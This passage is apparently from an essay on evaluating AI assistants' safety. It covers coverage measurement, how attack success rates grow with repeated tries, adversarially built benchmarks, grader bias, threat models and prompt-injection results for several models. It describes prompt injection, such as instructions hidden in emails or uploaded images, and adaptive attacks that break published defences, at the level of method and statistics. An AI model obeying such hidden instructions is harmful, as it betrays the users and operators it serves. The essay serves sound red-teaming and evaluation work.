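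The method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests and that attackers don't adapt, and neither assumption is safe for long. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual request can change the forecast a good deal. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to deployments about a thousand times larger than the test, while a popular chatbot handles billions of requests. The team also has to name the failure in advance, so forecasting can't replace a search for new kinds of failure.

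### Whether coverage can be measured at all

For a general-purpose system, some of these difficulties look fundamental. Coverage is a share, so measuring it requires a total. The specification of a tax program can supply one, but nobody can list everything people will ask a language model to do. Lanus and Freeman make the related point that developers intend AI systems for an "open universe" and so resist drawing boundaries around their use.

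Even with plenty of data, the coverage figure depends on how finely the auditor divides cases into categories. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, studied sensors that recognise what their wearer is doing. Dividing one dataset by activity gave 14 categories, and adding the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement gave 78. With a still finer division, about 95% of use fell into categories with fewer than five examples. They found a similar figure for hospital admissions. Because broader categories give a higher coverage figure, an auditor who wants high coverage, or a critic who wants low coverage, can get it through the choice of categories.

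This is a strong objection to any single percentage for coverage, but most teams only need to know which gap to work on next. A partial measure is often enough for that if they use the same categories throughout. Even if Prandi and colleagues' counts were wrong by a factor of ten, autonomy would still have far fewer questions than hallucination. The customer-service team doesn't need a complete list of requests to see that an untested language with 3% of traffic deserves attention before gift wrapping with 0.1%.

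The ranking is less useful for failures that are rare and very harmful, because logs provide little evidence of how often they will happen. It also leaves out anything nobody has listed. A team should therefore reserve some testing time for open-ended exploration by people who didn't write the list, and add what they find to the map.

When the team publishes a coverage figure, it should say what the figure is a percentage of. A claim like "Our tests cover 97% of last quarter's requests, sorted by language" is specific enough for a buyer to check or a critic to dispute, whereas "97% coverage" could refer to many different things.

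## How adversarial and non-adversarial test sets change the answer

Ranking gaps by their share of traffic works only when customers aren't trying to make the assistant fail. A few people will try, for example to get another customer's address. They choose what to send, so how rarely ordinary customers ask about gift wrapping doesn't predict how often an attacker will mention it.

A representative test set estimates how often a system fails in expected use. Testers build an adversarial set by searching for failures, a process often called red teaming. They may discard the inputs that the system handled well, so the failure rate on the set depends heavily on how they searched. The set can still show that a failure is possible and, if the testers kept records, how much work it took to find.

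### Why the usual bound fails under attack

The bound for representative tests works because the overall failure rate is an average that weights each kind of request by its share of use. An attacker who has found the weakest spot can send every request there. If the different kinds of request fail at rates *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, then:

attacker's success rate per try = the largest of *r*₁, *r*₂, …

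An attacker's chance of success doesn't depend on how common a type of question is in ordinary use. Suppose the team never tested gift-wrapping questions, and the assistant reveals an address in 20% of its answers to them. If these questions make up 0.1% of traffic, they add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate. But an attacker who asks only gift-wrapping questions succeeds on 20% of tries and has an 89% chance of getting at least one address in ten tries.

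Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point for any two sources of requests. A system might fail on a group of inputs that almost never appears in the test but makes up nearly everything it later receives. A test with no failures therefore puts no limit on the failure rate elsewhere, unless the team has reason to think the two sources are alike.

A 30% failure rate on adversarial prompts also doesn't mean that 30% of customers will see a failure. Kaur compared two well-known adversarial benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The prompts may still imitate real attacks well, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

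### What a clean search is worth

One successful attack disproves the claim that a system can't be made to fail, but the claim can't be proved by failed attacks, however many there are. A clean result gives limited assurance even against an attacker who only repeats what the testers did. Suppose *n* independent tries all fail, and the true success rate is at the 95% upper limit, calculated as for a clean probe. An attacker who makes another *n* tries of the same kind then has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, whatever the size of *n*. To show that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the testers would need about 5,840 tries with no successes.

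A skilled attacker also learns from each refusal, so the attempts aren't independent. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains, and asks how well it separates unsafe systems from acceptable ones. If a campaign would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure should lower someone's estimate of the chance that a system is unsafe from 50% to 10%. If it would instead break 85% of acceptable systems, its failure should lower the estimate only to 40%.

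Testers can estimate the 90% by running the same campaign against a system known to have the weakness. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their testers break them. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether testers found nothing because the model is robust or because they searched poorly.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. The claim is suitably modest, since milder jailbreaks, or critical ones that nobody has found, could still exist.

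### A 1% chance, repeated

The formula for lucky passes also applies to repeated attacks. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

That calculation assumes every harmful request has the same 1% chance of succeeding. The average would also be 1% if 2% of requests succeeded half the time and the rest never did.

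| Tries per request | Requests broken if all have a 1% chance | Requests broken if 2% have a 50% chance and the rest have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 2% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 2% |

A single-try test can't distinguish between these systems, although one is far safer than the other against a persistent attacker. If tries on the same request are independent, an average attack success rate of 1% per try can rise to at most about 63% after 100 tries. An attacker who learns from earlier tries could exceed that.

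Real systems tend to fall between the two columns. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100. If each try had had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%.

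The newer Claude Opus 5 shows the same pattern at much lower rates. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated attacker, with 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios, succeeded on 0.56% of its tries when the model could reason before answering and had no additional safeguards. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 of them, but it did so in only 13. Both figures are worth publishing, because 0.56% alone makes the risk sound negligible.

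Testers can forecast the effect of more tries if they keep the results for each request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances of success vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. It follows that, when the number of tries is large:

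share unbroken after *N* tries ≈ share unbroken after *n* tries × (*n*/*N*)^α

The exponent α comes from the test results and is small when many requests are very hard to break. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. For Opus 4.5, the share of requests still unbroken fell from 66% after ten tries to 37% after 100. If it shrank by the same factor with another tenfold increase in tries, about 21% would remain unbroken after 1,000.

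Repetition also multiplies grading errors. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, will flag at least one of 100 harmless answers about 63% of the time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an old and small model, 100 times each. A crude grader, which counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, reported success on all 50. A stricter grader found no successes when the model answered each request once, but it reported success on half the requests after 100 tries, and some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject. Testers who allow many tries should therefore have someone read each reported success before they announce that the system is broken.

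### Test sets built to defeat a particular model

Language-understanding researchers faced many of these problems before chatbots were common. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) wanted a test that models wouldn't soon master. The task was to decide whether a statement followed from a passage, contradicted it or did neither. Paid writers saw the model's answer to each statement they wrote and kept trying until they fooled it or ran out of tries. Other people then checked the writers' labels, and only statements that had fooled the model and passed this check could go into the test set.

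In the first round, the target was a version of the language model BERT. Three measurements of it came out very differently:

- It was right on 91.3% of an ordinary test set for the same task.
- Verified errors made up about 18% of the examples people wrote while trying to fool it.
- It scored 0% on the resulting test set, because the set contained only its failures.

The 0% reflects how Nie and colleagues built the set and is weak evidence of how good the model was. RoBERTa, a rival trained on the same task data, scored 47.6% on that set, although it was only 1.3 points ahead on the ordinary one. The effort needed to fool a model is a better measure of progress. Between the second and third rounds, with the limit fixed at ten tries, the average number of tries on Wikipedia passages rose from 6.4 to 7.4.

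In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued that collecting the failures of current models is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. A new model can top such a benchmark by making different mistakes rather than fewer, since the set leaves out questions that only the new model would get wrong. Selecting for failures can also remove questions that test skills current models have mastered, so the benchmark wouldn't show if a later model lost them.

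Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested whether such sets are fair. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter the easy examples out of four existing test sets, then compared all 18 on what remained. Filtering with a strong model made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after the strongest filtering.

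The model used for filtering usually fell the most. No model rose in the ranking when the test had been filtered with its own base model, and all but the weakest, which had little room to fall, dropped several places. The rest of the ranking was unstable too, partly because the scores were so close that a few answers could change the order. The filtering also favoured examples on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the "hard" questions may have been ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

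Those models are tiny by current standards, but current evaluations have the same selection problem. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with other companies' models on 1,130 prompt-injection attacks from a public competition, chosen partly because they worked on several models. It warned that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result wasn't directly comparable, since contestants had developed attacks against that model. In the coding test, attacks succeeded in 7.03% of tries against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. Some of that improvement could reflect attacks that suit older models better, because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios with an earlier set of models.

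### When attack success rates can be compared

An attack success rate usually means the share of harmful requests on which an attack eventually worked, not the share of tries that worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say that comparing such rates is meaningful when two conditions hold: the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and they must measure them validly.

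One published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined broke the first condition. It reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one, but the new method was allowed 392 responses to each request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while the older method got one. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success, so the comparison couldn't show which method was better. When Chouldechova's team repeated a set of plain requests 50 times each, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 elaborate methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries, though a different judge marked the answers.

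Changing the number of tries can reverse a ranking as well as inflate a score. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first try but better by the fifteenth. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, a 32-point lead became a 50-point deficit after they changed how many responses each attack could use and how one of the attacks searched.

A biased judge violates the second condition. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. For one system, it catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones. For the other, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The measured success rates are then 46% and 60%, although the systems are equally safe.

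Nguyen and colleagues found that the choice of grader can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. One of their eight attack methods ranked first under the crude grader, with a 96.0% success rate, and last under the stricter one, with 2.7%. They read 50 of the answers behind the 96.0% figure and found that the model had only restated the request in 31 of them.

The requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful requests about politics from an earlier study and judged that answering only one of them would clearly break the developer's policy.

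Their main remedy is to write a threat model before testing. It defines what counts as a successful attack, the range of goals attackers have, and the information, access and number of tries they get. Two teams can compare their attack success rates if they use the same threat model and equally accurate judges. A team also needs a threat model to check new attacks against when it decides whether to test again.

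### The same discovery, two answers

Suppose the customer-service team has both its representative set and an adversarial one. The first supports the claim that the assistant fails on fewer than 2% of requests, and the second supports the claim that testers found no way to make it reveal another customer's data. The same news can require different work on each set.

| What the team learns | Claim about the failure rate | Claim that testers found no leak |
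|---|---|---|
| It never tested a kind of request that makes up 0.1% of use | Disclose it | Probe it, if an attacker could exploit it |
| Second-language requests have grown from 3% to 12% of use | Reweight the results, or re-run if the requests themselves have changed | No new work if testers have already attacked in that language |
| Someone publishes a new class of attack | No new work unless ordinary use triggers the failure | Re-run if the attack is within the threat model and the existing tests don't stand in for it |
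| One probe prompt produces a failure | Compare the probe's failure rate with the break-even rate | Withdraw the claim |

The team should re-run the representative set when use has shifted or when the set missed a material share of use. If only the mix of languages has changed, reweighting the existing results may be enough. For example, if the assistant fails on 0.8% of main-language requests and 5% of second-language ones, the estimated overall failure rate rises from 0.9% to 1.3% when second-language requests grow from 3% to 12% of the total. But if the 5% comes from only 10 failures in 200 prompts, its upper limit is about 8%, and combining the upper limits for both languages gives slightly more than 2%. The team should then test more second-language prompts and keep the other results. If customers have started asking for different things within each language, the team needs a fresh sample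 because reweighting can't correct for that.

The team should re-run the adversarial set when a new class of attack falls within the threat model and the existing tests don't represent it. Suppose the threat model covers anyone who can use the chat window, and the company starts letting customers upload photos. Attackers could now hide instructions in an image, and no existing test includes an image, so both conditions hold. An attack that requires a stolen staff password fails the first condition. It may be serious, but it doesn't affect a claim about what customers can do through the chat window.

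Treating one class of attack as a stand-in for another requires evidence, because similar-looking tests can give different results. In Anthropic's July tests without additional safeguards, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 resisted attacks about equally well when writing code, with 0.45% and 0.56% of tries succeeding. When the models used a web browser, 29.7% and 3.7% of tries succeeded. The attackers differed between the two settings, so the size of the jump means little, but nobody could have predicted the browser result from the coding result. VentureBeat reported a similar contrast for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. No attack succeeded in 200 tries in a restricted coding environment, while 78.6% succeeded within 200 tries when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards.

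Testing a defence against old attacks may not show how well it withstands an attacker who studies it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

### After a probe succeeds

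A probe of an adversarial gap can disprove a claim more easily than it can support one. If the probe finds a leak, the claim "we found no way to make the assistant leak" is no longer true, and the company doesn't need a full re-run to know that. It should withdraw or narrow the claim and start on a repair. If the probe finds nothing, the team can extend its claim to the new class only if the search was about as thorough as the searches behind the rest of the claim. Ten quick tries may be enough to answer a question about an average, but they are a weak test of what a determined attacker could do.

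After an attack succeeds, a full re-run is useful for measuring the extent of the problem, such as how many kinds of data the assistant can leak and how many tries a leak takes. It is also useful for checking the repair, because repeating the successful attack shows only whether the repair blocks that attack.

According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, two further checks are necessary. The first uses attacks that the repairers have never seen, to test whether the improvement is general. In the second, attackers adapt to the repair and try again, to test whether the repair has only moved the weakness somewhere else.

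*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol along these lines for a newer group of defences, which control what actions an agent may take. The attacker knows the defence's rules, and the testers also measure how much useful work the agent still does, because an agent that refuses everything is secure but useless. For the same reason, the customer-service team should run its representative set again after any substantial repair, since the repaired assistant might refuse ordinary customers who ask about their own address.

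### What goes wrong when the sets are pooled

If a company pools representative and adversarial prompts into one safety score, the score depends on how many attacks the team happened to write, so it doesn't estimate anything that a customer or an attacker would experience. Suppose the assistant fails on 16 of 2,000 representative prompts and 60 of 200 adversarial ones. The pooled failure rate is 76 in 2,200, or 3.5%, which seems to break the 2% limit even though the rate in ordinary use is 0.8%. With 1,000 adversarial prompts and the same success rate for attacks, the pooled rate would be 10.5%.

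Pooling the two sets can also hide worse performance in ordinary use. If the next version fails on 40 representative prompts and 20 adversarial ones, the pooled failure rate falls from 3.5% to 2.7%, while the failure rate on representative prompts rises from 0.8% to 2%. A company that looked only at the pooled rate would release the new version, even though it fails more often for most customers.

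The same mistake can happen gradually. After release, people report prompts that make the assistant fail, and an engineer adds each one to the representative set. After a year there are 240 of them. Until someone fixes those failures, the measured failure rate is 256 in 2,240, or 11.4%. Once someone fixes them all, the rate drops to 0.7%, slightly better than the original 0.8%. If the reported prompts hardly ever occur in ordinary use, and the fixes affect nothing else, ordinary customers have seen no change at any point. A comparison with a rival would also be unfair, because nobody selected the 240 prompts for making the rival fail.

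The reported prompts belong in a separate regression set, which the team runs on every new version to check that old failures haven't returned. If a report also reveals a kind of ordinary request that the representative set lacks, the team should add a random sample of such requests from its logs, in proportion to their share of use. It should include the prompt that caused the complaint only if the draw picks it. Bowman and Dahl suggested a similar division for research, with frequent tests on a conventional benchmark and occasional organised contests to break the systems.

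### Whether adversarial testing ever ends

Someone can always think of another attack, so a rule that new attacks trigger new tests might seem to commit a team to testing forever. It doesn't if the team claims only what a particular search found. The customer-service team might write:

"Six testers spent 40 hours each on the March version, using only the chat window and up to 100 tries per goal. None obtained another customer's name, address or order."

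The work needed to support that statement is finite, because the statement doesn't cover new attacks that need more access than the chat window or take 5,000 tries. If someone later succeeds within the stated limits, the record of what the six testers did will still be accurate, but the company can no longer rely on it as a reason to think the data is safe.

Researchers disagree about how much advantage a test should give the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, as security researchers normally do, and argue that a defence isn't truly secure if it can be broken with a day's work on ordinary hardware. Anthropic also lets its test attackers practise on the exact scenarios and try many times, but calls this deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and risk detection with each try. Both positions are reasonable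 for different decisions. Testing against an attacker with these advantages is better for finding weaknesses, while an estimate of how many customers will be harmed has to allow for detection. If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who is reliably blocked after 20 tries has an 18% chance of succeeding, compared with 63% over 100 tries.

A company could abuse this freedom by changing the threat model after each embarrassment, or by deciding afterwards that a successful attack doesn't count. Shortly after Claude Fable 5's general release in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it and Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Outsiders can judge such a dispute only if the developer published its definition of a successful attack beforehand. The company should also check its limits on effort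 against its logs. If the logs show people making 500 tries at a time, a claim based on 100 tries no longer covers the company's actual attackers, and the team should search again with the higher limit.
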